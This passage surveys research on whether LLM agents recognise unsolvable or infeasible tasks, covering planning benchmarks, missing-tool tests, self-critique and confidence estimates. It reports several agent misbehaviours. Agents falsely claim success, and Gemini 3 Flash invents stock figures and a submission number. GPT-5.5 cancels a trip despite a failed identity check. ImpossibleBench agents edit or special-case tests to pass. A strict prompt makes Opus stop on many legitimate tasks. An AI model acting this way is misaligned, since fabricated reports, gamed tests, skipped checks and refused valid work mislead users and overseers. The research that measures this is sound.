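In the offline set-up, the model reads the description and returns either a complete plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE". VAL checks the answer once, and the model gets no second attempt. This is direct planning without the retries. The group compared six ways of prompting:

- Direct prompting asks for the plan straight away.
- Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason in writing first.
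- Plan-and-Solve asks first for a list of subgoals.
- Step-Back asks first for the general constraints of the task.
- Self-Refine has the model criticise its draft and revise it.
- Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several continuations of a partial plan, score them and keep the best.

In the online set-up, the model works in an agentic loop with nine tools. Seven only provide information, such as the rules or the current state. The "act" tool carries out one action and, if the action is legal, confirms only that it happened. The agent uses "submit" to end the run and claim either that it has reached the goal or that the task is unsolvable. The prompt explains both options.

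An illegal action ends the run as a failure. The group chose this rule because such an action could be dangerous or physically impossible in a real system. A misspelt name or a badly formed call only produces an error message. In one LoadBalancing task, the agent has to move all traffic to one server and switch off the other. The run fails if the agent tries to switch off the second server while it still handles traffic. GPT-4o solved this task in eight calls: three to gather information, four to act and one to submit.

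Every call counts towards a limit that the agent does not know. For a solvable task, the limit is three times the length of the shortest plan or 20 calls, whichever is greater. For an unsolvable task, it is 40 calls.

The group built three agents for each model. ReAct writes down a thought before each call. Reflexion also receives short written lessons after badly formed calls. Critic uses a separate call to the same model to approve or reject each action and submission before it takes effect. Each of the four models attempted all 50 tasks once with each of the six prompts, for 1,200 offline runs, and once as each of the three agents, for 600 online runs.

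### A robot that cannot pick anything up

One of the unsolvable Gripper tasks shows how short the argument for impossibility can be. The robot has two grippers and three kinds of action:

| Action | What must hold beforehand | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move to another room | That room is not locked | The robot's position |
| Pick up a ball | The robot is in the ball's room and the gripper is free | The gripper holds the ball and is no longer free |
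| Drop a ball | The gripper holds the ball | The ball is in the robot's room and the gripper is free |

At the start, neither gripper is free and neither holds a ball. The robot cannot pick up a ball, because that requires a free gripper. Only dropping a ball frees a gripper, and the robot has no ball to drop. It can still move, but that changes only its own position, so it can never reach a goal that requires moving a ball.

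The states the robot can reach form an unsolvability certificate like those described earlier. In each of these states, the balls are in their original places and the grippers are neither free nor holding anything.

Offline, the models recognised this task as unsolvable in 13 of 24 runs. They recognised the other nine unsolvable tasks in only 9 of 216 runs, or 4%. They missed both unsolvable Blocksworld tasks in all 48 offline runs, although o1-preview had sometimes recognised a contradictory goal of this kind.

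No online agent recognised the Gripper task in 12 runs. If the runs were independent, a difference this large in favour of the offline set-up would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The way the tools present the state may partly explain the difference. In the group's printed example, the state tool lists only true facts, so an agent would have to notice that no free gripper is listed. An agent that tried to pick up a ball would also lose the run immediately, before it could learn from the failure.

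### Better results with whole plans

All four models solved fewer tasks online than offline:

| Model | Direct prompting | Best offline prompt | ReAct (best or joint best agent) | Unsolvable tasks recognised offline | Unsolvable tasks recognised online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 8 of 60 | 6 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 10 of 60 | 3 of 30 |
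| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0 of 60 | 1 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 of 60 | 0 of 30 |

GPT-4o achieved the best offline result, 77.5%, with chain-of-thought prompting. The best online result was 40%. Comparing the two slightly overstates the gap, because the offline figure is the best of six prompts and the online figure is the best of three agents. Direct prompting beat ReAct by 5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all prompts and agents, the models solved 38% of the solvable tasks offline and 21% online.

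The differences between prompts are less certain. GPT-4o gained nine tasks and lost one with chain-of-thought prompting, but no gain, including this one, remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only 40 solvable tasks, the study could detect only large effects. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and did worse for three of the four models.

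The models recognised that the task was unsolvable in 32 of the 360 runs on unsolvable tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for 27 of these, but even their best configurations recognised only four of the ten unsolvable tasks. In the 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, a model wrongly claimed that the task was unsolvable only once.

Most failed online runs ended with an illegal action. The prompt advised agents to check the current state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. They never checked it in 58% of the runs in which they took any action. A perfect agent could keep track of the state without checking, because the actions have predictable effects. These agents evidently could not, and checking would have exposed many of their mistakes.

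Agents also stopped too early by wrongly claiming success. Of ReAct's 160 runs on solvable tasks, 37 succeeded, 107 ended with an illegal action and one used up its calls. The other 15 stopped before reaching the goal. At most one of these can have falsely claimed that the task was unsolvable, so at least 14 must have falsely claimed success. The simulator of Göbel and colleagues reported after every action whether the agent had reached the goal, which would have exposed this mistake.

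### Why an agent never has to do worse

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, an online agent can always do at least as well as a given offline planner. The agent must be able to collect all the information in the offline description through a fixed series of calls, and its budget must be large enough. The proof describes an agent that imitates the planner:

1. The agent makes the information calls and reconstructs the offline description.
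2. It runs the offline planner internally, with the same random choices. This uses no calls to the environment.
3. If the planner answers "UNSOLVABLE", the agent submits that claim. If the planner produces a plan, the agent carries out the actions in order and then submits.

If the planner's answer is wrong, the planner scores zero and the agent cannot score less. If the planner correctly calls the task unsolvable, so does the agent. If the planner gives a valid plan, each action leads to the same state in the simulator as in the validator, because both start from the same state and apply the same rules. Every action is therefore legal when the agent reaches it, so the rule about illegal actions never ends the run, and the last action reaches the goal.

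Imitating a plan of L actions takes c + L + 1 calls, where c is the number of information calls. This study has four information calls, which cover the task overview, the objects, the rules and the current state. A 14-action plan therefore takes 19 calls, and the budget is 42 calls for a task whose shortest plan has 14 actions. Every successful offline plan in the study would have fitted within its task's budget.

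So the environment did not force the agents to do worse. The harsh treatment of illegal actions does not explain the gap either, since a single illegal action also makes an offline plan fail. The group conclude that the fault lies with the agent. They suspect that it is overconfident, committing to actions before it has a complete plan and relying on beliefs about the state that it rarely checks.

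But "the agent" here means the model together with its prompt and software, and the proof does not show which of these is at fault. The prompt included the instruction "Propose ONE grounded action at a time", which may have discouraged the model from working out a whole plan first. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) used similar wording in a prompt, "only one single step at a time".

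The descriptions also differed. In the server task, the offline description states that one named server must handle all the traffic. The online overview asks the agent to combine the traffic on one server "if possible" and switch off the other. Both lead to the same final state, but the online agent has to work out what that state is. The two versions are equivalent in the proof because they contain the same information, but one may be much easier for a language model to use.

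The obvious next experiment, which the group did not run, would be to give an agent the offline description and have it write a complete plan before carrying it out. If that closed the gap, the cause would be how the online agents were prompted, not a basic inability of the models to act in a loop.

### One false claim against six early exits

In the Blocksworld experiment of Göbel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly gave up in six of 102 agentic runs, or about 6%. The agents of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did so in at most one of 480 runs on solvable tasks, or 0.2%. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. On Blocksworld alone, their agents wrongly gave up in at most one of 96 online runs, but with so few runs, the comparison is only modest evidence of a real difference.

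The two studies do establish that offering a model a way to give up is not enough to make it do so wrongly. The four older models had an explicit call for declaring a task unsolvable and hardly ever misused it, while Haiku 4.5 gave up without having any such tool. Neither study shows why the rates differ, because the set-ups differ in almost every respect:

| | Göbel and colleagues, agentic loop | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, online |
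|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four older, non-reasoning models |
| Blocksworld problems | Up to more than 30 blocks | Shortest plans of 4 to 14 actions |
| Illegal action | The agent can continue | The run ends |
| Reply to a legal action | New state and whether the goal is reached | Confirmation only |
| Limit | 180 seconds | At least 20 calls |
| Starting again | The agent can reset | Not possible |
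| Average tokens per run | About 170,000 | About 26,000 for ReAct |

If the first illegal action ends a run, an agent that would give up after repeated failures may never get the chance to quit. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 2% chance of quitting after each setback. After ten setbacks, the chance that it has quit is 18%, close to the share of Haiku's unsuccessful runs that ended in an early exit (6 of 34).

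The results for Critic suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When the critic rejected an action, the run continued, so an agent could have several actions rejected in one run. Critic used up its budget in 15% of its runs on solvable tasks (24 of 160), but still made at most one false claim of unsolvability. The older models apparently kept going even when failure did not end the run. However, a rejection by a second copy of the model may affect an agent differently from a failed action in a simulator.

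Some online agents might also have recognised that the task was unsolvable if an illegal action had not ended their run first. About nine in ten of the online runs that missed an unsolvable task ended this way. But the offline models, which were not interrupted like this, recognised only 9% of the unsolvable tasks, about the same as the agents.

The online agents averaged only 5.8 actions per run. Haiku 4.5 worked on much larger problems and used over six times as many tokens as an average ReAct run. This gave it more time to accumulate failures that it could mistake for evidence that a problem was unsolvable, but neither group of researchers varied run length alone.

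In the direct runs of Göbel and colleagues, retries could have hidden false claims that a problem was unsolvable. Offline answers in the newer study were final, so its 960 offline runs on solvable tasks, with at most one false claim, are better evidence that non-reasoning models rarely make this mistake in a single answer. They do not show the same for reasoning models, and o1-preview did make such claims in single answers.

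Haiku 4.5 may be quicker to give up than the older models, though a comparison on other tasks gives this little support. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on 263 pairs of tasks for tool-using agents. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task has a small change, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. Haiku 4.5 correctly held back on 66% of the changed tasks and GPT-4o on 44%.

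The two models were about equally likely to hold back when they should have acted. Liu and colleagues report each model's discrimination, d′, and its threshold, c, using the same signal detection theory as in the WebArena calculation. The rate of false alarms follows from

f = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a share. GPT-4o has a d′ of 0.99 and a c of 0.54, and Haiku 4.5 has 1.46 and 0.29. Both give an f of about 15%. On these tasks, Haiku 4.5 was better at telling the two cases apart and no more likely to stop without good reason. But the tasks involve such things as missing information and risky actions, and a model may behave differently after a long struggle with a planning problem.

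*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) provides stronger evidence that the set-up matters. It tested agents on making items in part of the video game Minecraft, and one agent used the same version of GPT-4o-mini that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues later used. This agent had up to 30 steps and could look up recipes, and invalid moves only produced error messages. It could also end a run by calling the task impossible, and the prompt included an example of this.

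Of the 117 tasks, 20 were impossible because the agent lacked a necessary material. GPT-4o-mini called "impossible" an average of 0.60 times per run. Because the call ends the run, the model gave up in about 70 of every 117 runs. Even if it recognised all 20 impossible tasks, it must have wrongly given up on about 50 of the 97 solvable ones. In the newer study, the same model made at most one false claim in 360 runs on solvable tasks.

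A fixed tendency in GPT-4o-mini to give up or persist cannot explain such different rates. The example in the prompt may have encouraged it to give up, as the hint in WebArena did with GPT-4. Missing materials are also a more plausible obstacle in a crafting game than in Blocksworld, and the agent could keep playing after its mistakes. Dagan and colleagues did not test the effects of these features separately.

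Allowing GPT-4o-mini to give up lowered its success rate in the crafting game only from 23% to 20%. Like GPT-4 on WebArena, it would probably have failed most of the solvable tasks that it abandoned.

An experimenter could test whether fatal errors suppress early exits by running Haiku 4.5 twice on the same Blocksworld problems, changing only whether an illegal action ends the run. Running GPT-4o in the same simulator would then show how much the result depends on the model.

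## Tool-using agents when a needed tool is missing

Most agents work outside formal planning, on tasks such as booking a flight or searching a company's records. Such a task can be impossible because the agent lacks a tool it needs. The models in the previous section recognised only about 9% of unsolvable planning tasks. Recent models notice a missing tool far more often, but the best reported detection rate comes from a test that did not measure how often models wrongly stopped on solvable tasks.

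### Removing the tool that every successful run used

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, describe an automatic way of making feasible tasks impossible. Their method, FeasiGen, has three steps:

1. Collect tasks in which the agent may use only a fixed list of tools.
2. Run GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on each task and record which tools the successful runs used.
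3. Find the tools that every successful run used, and remove them from the list.

Suppose three agents each find a flight in a different way, but all pay for it with the same tool. FeasiGen would remove that payment tool and leave the others. It produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 tasks in four existing benchmarks.

A few successful runs cannot prove that no other route exists, so two annotators checked 283 of the tasks. They confirmed 268 (94.7%) as infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job. For example, in one task the dictionary was missing but a wiki and a search engine were still available. In two more, the user's request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up.

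The prompt told agents to judge whether a task was feasible before starting and, if it was not, to reply with "STOP" and the name of whatever was missing. It also forbade them to use unrelated tools as a workaround or to answer from their own knowledge. A task is therefore infeasible if an agent cannot complete it within these rules, even if the model knows the answer.

### How often agents carried on

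All nine models missed many of the infeasible tasks. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Original tasks solved | Infeasible tasks on which it continued | Average tokens when it stopped | Average tokens when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
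| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Continuing used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping. The averages for continuing and stopping come from different tasks, so longer tasks may explain part of the gap. The amounts are also small. By the rule given earlier, even a slim chance of success justifies using a few thousand tokens, unless the agent could do damage along the way.

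Many of the agents that continued answered without persisting in a search for a solution. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 cases by hand, and in 91 the agent had called none of the required tools. They suspect that the models remembered answers from the public benchmarks. They also report that agents correctly completed hundreds of infeasible tasks, but for each of the nine models this number equals the number of tasks on which it failed to stop. The figures therefore probably count every task on which the agent missed the infeasibility, whether or not its answer was right.

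Reasoning before answering made two mid-sized Qwen models less likely to continue wrongly, lowering the rate by 14.6 percentage points for each. For the largest Qwen model, it raised the rate slightly, from 40.0% to 44.7%. The reasoning version tended to suggest outside services the user could try, whereas the other version said briefly that it lacked the tool. Only the second reply clearly counts as stopping, though a user might find both equally honest.

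### Whether the planner also stopped on feasible tasks

The group then split the work between two models. A planner breaks the task into steps and identifies the capabilities it needs, and an executor calls the tools. The best pair, with Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, wrongly continued on 2.6% of the infeasible tasks, compared with 57.8% for the same Qwen model working alone.

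The paper's introduction gives a less extreme comparison, a fall from 54.6% to 17.5%, and calls it an average, but these figures match the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a GPT-5.5 planner. Since GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of 23.5%, most of that improvement could come from leaving the judgement to GPT-5.5, which is better at it.

Cheng and colleagues think planning exposes missing tools before the agent starts work. That is plausible, but a planner that stopped too readily would produce the same low rates. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a test on feasible tasks, and the group ran the pairs only on infeasible ones.

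The combined score in the paper's appendix does not fill the gap. It is meant to reward an agent for stopping on infeasible tasks and completing feasible ones. For the pairs, however, the group took the second part from the executor's results when it worked alone. On the largest of the four benchmarks, with 1,453 original tasks and 445 infeasible ones, GPT-OSS-120B alone solved 79.8% of the originals, and the best pair stopped on 96.9% of the infeasible tasks. The pair's score is therefore

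(0.798 × 1,453 + 0.969 × 445) / 1,898 ≈ 83.8%.

A planner that answered "STOP" to everything would raise the second term to 445 and score 84.5%. But a pair with this planner would complete no tasks, and its true score would be 23.4%.

There is indirect evidence that the best pair stopped on some feasible tasks. The annotators' check suggests that about 55 of the 1,036 tasks were still feasible (33 to 89, allowing for sampling error), but the pair continued on only about 28. Even if all of those were feasible, it would have wrongly stopped on the other feasible tasks.

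The single agents may also have stopped on solvable tasks. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B stopped most often on infeasible tasks and solved the fewest original tasks. False stops could partly explain their lower success on the original tasks, but the published success rates do not separate false stops from other failures.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

AgentAbstain measures both errors with 263 pairs of tasks. Liu and colleagues made the second task in each pair by changing one thing in the instructions, the data or the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o had similar rates of false stops on this set.

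In one pair, the agent has to check that disaster-relief supplies are available before requesting them. The changed version lacks the tool for checking. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the missing tool and offered the user three options. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools at all, invented stock figures such as 1,200 bottles of water, and reported a submission number that did not exist.

An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. Always acting passes every original task and fails every changed one, so its paired score is zero, and the same is true in reverse for always refusing. If the score were instead the average over all tasks, either policy would get 50%. An agent that ignored the tasks and held back at random with probability r would pass a pair with probability

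r(1 − r),

which is at most 25%, when r is one half. A higher score requires the agent to respond to the detail that changed.

The group ran 17 models once on each task. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. The best paired score was 59.5%. Success on one version of a task was a poor predictor of success on the other, and any relationship was slightly negative.

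Avoiding the harmful or unjustified action counts as correct only if the agent also tells the user that there is a problem. In 17.8% of the runs on changed tasks, the agent avoided such an action but gave no clear warning, so the run counted as a failure. If these runs counted as correct, the best paired score would be 74.7%.

### Two models with the same score

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place. Gemini passed 35 pairs that Opus failed, and Opus passed 36 that Gemini failed. Their errors were nevertheless quite different:

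| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed when it should act | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| Passed when it should hold back | 65.4% | 79.0% |
| Passed both versions | 59.5% | 59.4% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.06 | 1.73 |
| Threshold, c | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| False stops, f | about 6% | about 19% |

A positive c means the model needs stronger evidence before it stops. Opus was close to neutral, while Gemini leaned towards acting. Gemini may also have been better at telling the two versions apart. At Opus's threshold, Gemini's d′ would give about 85% correct stops and 15% false stops, both slightly better than Opus's results. But the 95% intervals for the two d′ values overlap, so this advantage is uncertain.

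Which model is better depends on how common problematic tasks are. Half of the tasks in AgentAbstain call for holding back, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If only one task in twenty did, then by the formula from the first section, about 39% of Gemini's stops would be justified, compared with 18% of Opus's. Opus would still stop on more of the problematic tasks, which may matter more if a mistake cannot be undone.

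Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt asks for more caution. They added a strict rule that told agents to check the request and the tools first, and to refuse or ask if anything was wrong:

| | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should hold back | Passed both | d′ | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary prompt | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 1.49 | 5.4% |
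| Gemini 3 Flash, strict rule | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 1.90 | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary prompt | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 1.73 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict rule | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 1.77 | 40.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash had often acted when it should have stopped, and the rule helped it a great deal. It also seems to have become better at telling the tasks apart, though the group wrote the rule with the benchmark's categories in mind. Opus stopped more often without getting better at telling the tasks apart. A test with only changed tasks would have shown the rise from 79.0% to 92.9% but not the doubling of false stops. FeasiGen's planner results could hide a similar problem.

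### Inability and other reasons to hold back

An agent may have good reason to hold back from a task that it could easily carry out. If a user asks it to "clean up" an inbox, it can delete messages, but the user may have wanted it to archive them. Only some of AgentAbstain's eight categories concern tasks that the agent cannot complete as requested. Paired scores vary widely between them:

| Reason to hold back | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Average of 17 models |
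|---|---|---|---|
| A needed tool is missing | 96.7% | 80.0% | 67% |
| A needed tool keeps failing | 49.2% | 66.3% | 56% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 63.5% | 68.6% | 33% |
| The request lacks a necessary detail | 69.4% | 55.3% | 51% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | 33.3% | 50.0% | 39% |
| The action is high-stakes and unconfirmed | 53.3% | 48.1% | 36% |
| Sources of information conflict | 36.7% | 40.0% | 28% |
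| The agent discovers a risk along the way | 74.2% | 66.7% | 55% |

Missing tools were the easiest category. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 held back on the changed version every time they had passed the original. Opus failed 20% of the pairs because it did not complete originals that it should have. The best overall score of 59.5% is therefore a poor measure of how well models recognise that they lack a tool, although each category has only 30 to 39 pairs.

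Contradictory instructions also make a task impossible, and the models handled them much worse. On average, they passed about 90% of the original tasks in this category and 41% of the changed ones. One changed task asked for records that were both resolved and not resolved. Gemini 3 Flash made 35 tool calls and then presented one resolved and one unresolved record. o1-preview had reinterpreted impossible Blocksworld goals in a similar way.

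A failing tool differs from a missing one because the agent discovers the failure only by calling the tool. In one task, agents were to cancel a trip only if the traveller passed an identity check, but the checking tool always returned an error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called it, but confirmed the traveller's identity from the account record and then cancelled.

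Liu and colleagues examined the three categories in which the problem appears only during the run. They found that in 74% of the failures the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's reply, so it did not need better information. These agents may have underestimated the problem, or recognised it and put finishing the task first.

Coding agents can also make an impossible task look complete. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for existing software tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass only by exploiting the tests, for example by editing them or writing code that recognised a particular test. Agents had instructions to stop and explain if they found such a flaw, yet GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered test result and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. When agents could also end the run by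 flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues report that performance on the original tasks fell relatively little, so the option prevented many bad solutions from the OpenAI models without causing them to abandon much feasible work.

### When another tool would do

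Agents sometimes give up after a tool call fails, even though they could still complete the task. In another AgentAbstain task, the agent had to find an event that could be in any of three systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 gave up after one system returned "not found", while Claude Opus 4.7 searched all three. In a task about a reservation, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave the checking tool a booking reference when it needed an internal number. They treated the resulting error as final, although another tool would have converted the reference to that number. These are individual cases that annotators picked out, so they don't show how often agents make this mistake.

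Two larger tests suggest that agents seldom give up as soon as a tool fails, but often do not find a substitute. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) disabled the first suitable function that an agent tried on each of 830 questions, but left other functions that could still produce the answer. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. More than half of the failures happened because the agent's searches of a library of 4,450 functions never returned the right one. When only useless functions were left, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep going. All of these models are now old.

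*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) made the substitute easier to find by listing it among the agent's tools. It tested 12 newer models on 300 cases in which a tool had just returned an error, and none refused outright more than 2% of the time. A separate test removed a necessary tool and asked for a complete plan. GPT-5 refused 75% of those tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16%, and the small open model Qwen3VL-30B refused 2%. GPT-5 thus seems to have distinguished a broken tool that had a substitute from a missing tool that had none, while Qwen3VL-30B almost never refused in either case. However, the broken-tool cases covered only the agent's next action, so they cannot show whether an agent would give up after a long series of failures, as Haiku 4.5 may have done in Blocksworld.

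## Better feedback and outside checks on the decision to stop

Agents often notice a problem in a tool's reply and carry on anyway, and Haiku 4.5 gave up on Blocksworld problems that were solvable from every position it reached. Researchers have tried to improve such decisions by asking the model to check itself, giving it better information, or letting a separate program decide when a run may end. Outside checks have worked better, but most of the tests concern errors other than falsely claiming that a problem is unsolvable.

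### Models as judges of their own plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by criticising them. In each round, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it in response to a second prompt. If it found a fault, its criticism went into the next round's prompt, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with a loop in which a reliable program checked the answers, and with asking GPT-4 again from scratch until the program accepted an answer.

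The experiments used 100 problems from each of four domains. Two were Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. The other two were Blocksworld and a version of it with disguised names.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
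| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program replies only that the answer is wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Up to 25 fresh answers, checked by program | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Correct answers that GPT-4 rejected | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |

The last row comes from a separate test of GPT-4 as a checker. Self-criticism made three of the four results worse because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and often replaced them with wrong ones. In graph colouring, it accepted 4% of the correct answers and 7% of the incorrect ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct.

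Specific feedback can help with planning, at least when it identifies an illegal action. In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, while even 25 fresh answers reached only 72%. With 100 problems, gaps of that size are unlikely to be luck. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gains came from having many guesses and a reliable checker, but these results don't fit their further claim that the detail of the feedback hardly mattered.

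A later experiment with a newer model than GPT-4 found that self-criticism can work. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro to go through its plan one action at a time, look up the preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, success rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five checks. With a real validator in the same loop, success reached 91.5%.

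Most of the improvement came from the instructions. On slightly larger problems, the full instructions raised success from about 56% to 79.5%. Without the rules of the domain, success was 74.4%. Removing the numbered steps as well lowered it to 64.0%, and removing the instruction to verify each action left it at 57.5%. The model did well as a critic when it imitated a validator. It rarely rejected a correct plan, and most of its remaining errors came from accepting faulty ones.

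This method checks the actions in a plan, so it can't check a model's claim that no plan exists. The model's success at checking plans is therefore little reason to trust its judgement that a problem is unsolvable.

### Predicting success before and during a run

A model could still make good decisions about stopping if it could estimate its chance of success. Researchers usually measure this ability with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AUROC does not measure whether the estimates are too high overall.

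Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and each model could solve half of its contracts. If it accepted a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the others, its expected profit per contract was

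(a − b) / 2 dollars.

Accepting everything therefore earned nothing on average. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts, which increased its profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them. Sonnet did not get better at recognising which tasks it could do, so its gain came from a better threshold for accepting contracts.

The results during long tasks are less encouraging. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting success.

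Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite trend with newer models. On 100 harder software tasks, they asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. The same model did the work and made the estimates.

| | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
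| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.5 began far too confident and ended too pessimistic. Its confidence fell in 97% of runs, by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have been about as likely to end a successful run as a failed one. If Haiku 4.5's confidence behaves similarly, this could explain why it abandoned solvable Blocksworld problems in long runs, though nobody has measured its confidence in those runs.

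The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so they don't show whether newer models have generally become more doubtful. The second study's prompt also asked the model to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

Prompts can lower a model's confidence without making it better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs in a finished solution, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence estimates by 11 points for correct solutions and 12 points for faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 and 16 points. Claude's larger drop for faulty solutions would be an improvement, but with 100 tasks it could be due to chance.

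Even a good AUROC can be misleading in an agentic loop, because failed attempts tend to last longer and the number of steps taken can itself predict failure. An agent's self-assessment is useful for deciding when to stop only if it adds information beyond the step count. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares the confidence of two Qwen2.5 agents, before any special training, with a baseline that uses only the step count. On simulated household tasks, the agents' confidence had AUROCs of 0.740 and 0.698, while the step count did better, with 0.817 and 0.755.

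### One true sentence about a lost board

The progress-signal explanation of the Blocksworld exits suggests that if models judge their own progress poorly, supplying that judgement from outside might help. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with recent models. It has 114 levels of six puzzle games, which agents play by clicking and dragging on a screen. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place, and the player can move a screw only to an empty hole. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up a hole. When no free holes are left, the level is lost, but the game shows no message saying so and rejects every further move.

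Unlike Blocksworld, this game has dead ends. The level is solvable from its starting position, so an agent that reaches a dead end should restart rather than carry on or call the whole puzzle impossible.

The group restored 24 Bolt Unscrew boards that a program had certified as lost and let GPT-5.6-Sol continue from each one. In a second condition, they added a true statement that the board required recovery. In a third, they also named the restart button.

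| On 24 lost boards | No hint | True statement about the board |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 8 | 23 |
| Blamed a missed click or similar error | About two thirds | 3 |

Across three GPT-5.6 models, telling the agent that the board was lost raised recoveries from 7 of 18 to 16 of 18. Naming the restart button added nothing, so the agent already knew how to restart but had not concluded that the board was lost. No agent restarted on the solvable control boards, so the higher recovery rate did not come from a general readiness to restart.

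However, the statement was always true and came from researchers who already knew the answer. An agent that trusts such a statement would presumably also restart after a false one. In another game, Nut and Bolt, no model recovered, with or without the hints.

Recovering also did not lead to success. None of the 153 continuations finished the level, and 34 of the 45 hinted runs that recovered ran into a new dead end. The agents' written summaries of their failures help explain this, because they suggest that the agents could know an attempt had failed without knowing what to change in the next one. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed faulty clicks or missing observations and never mentioned that the free holes had run out.

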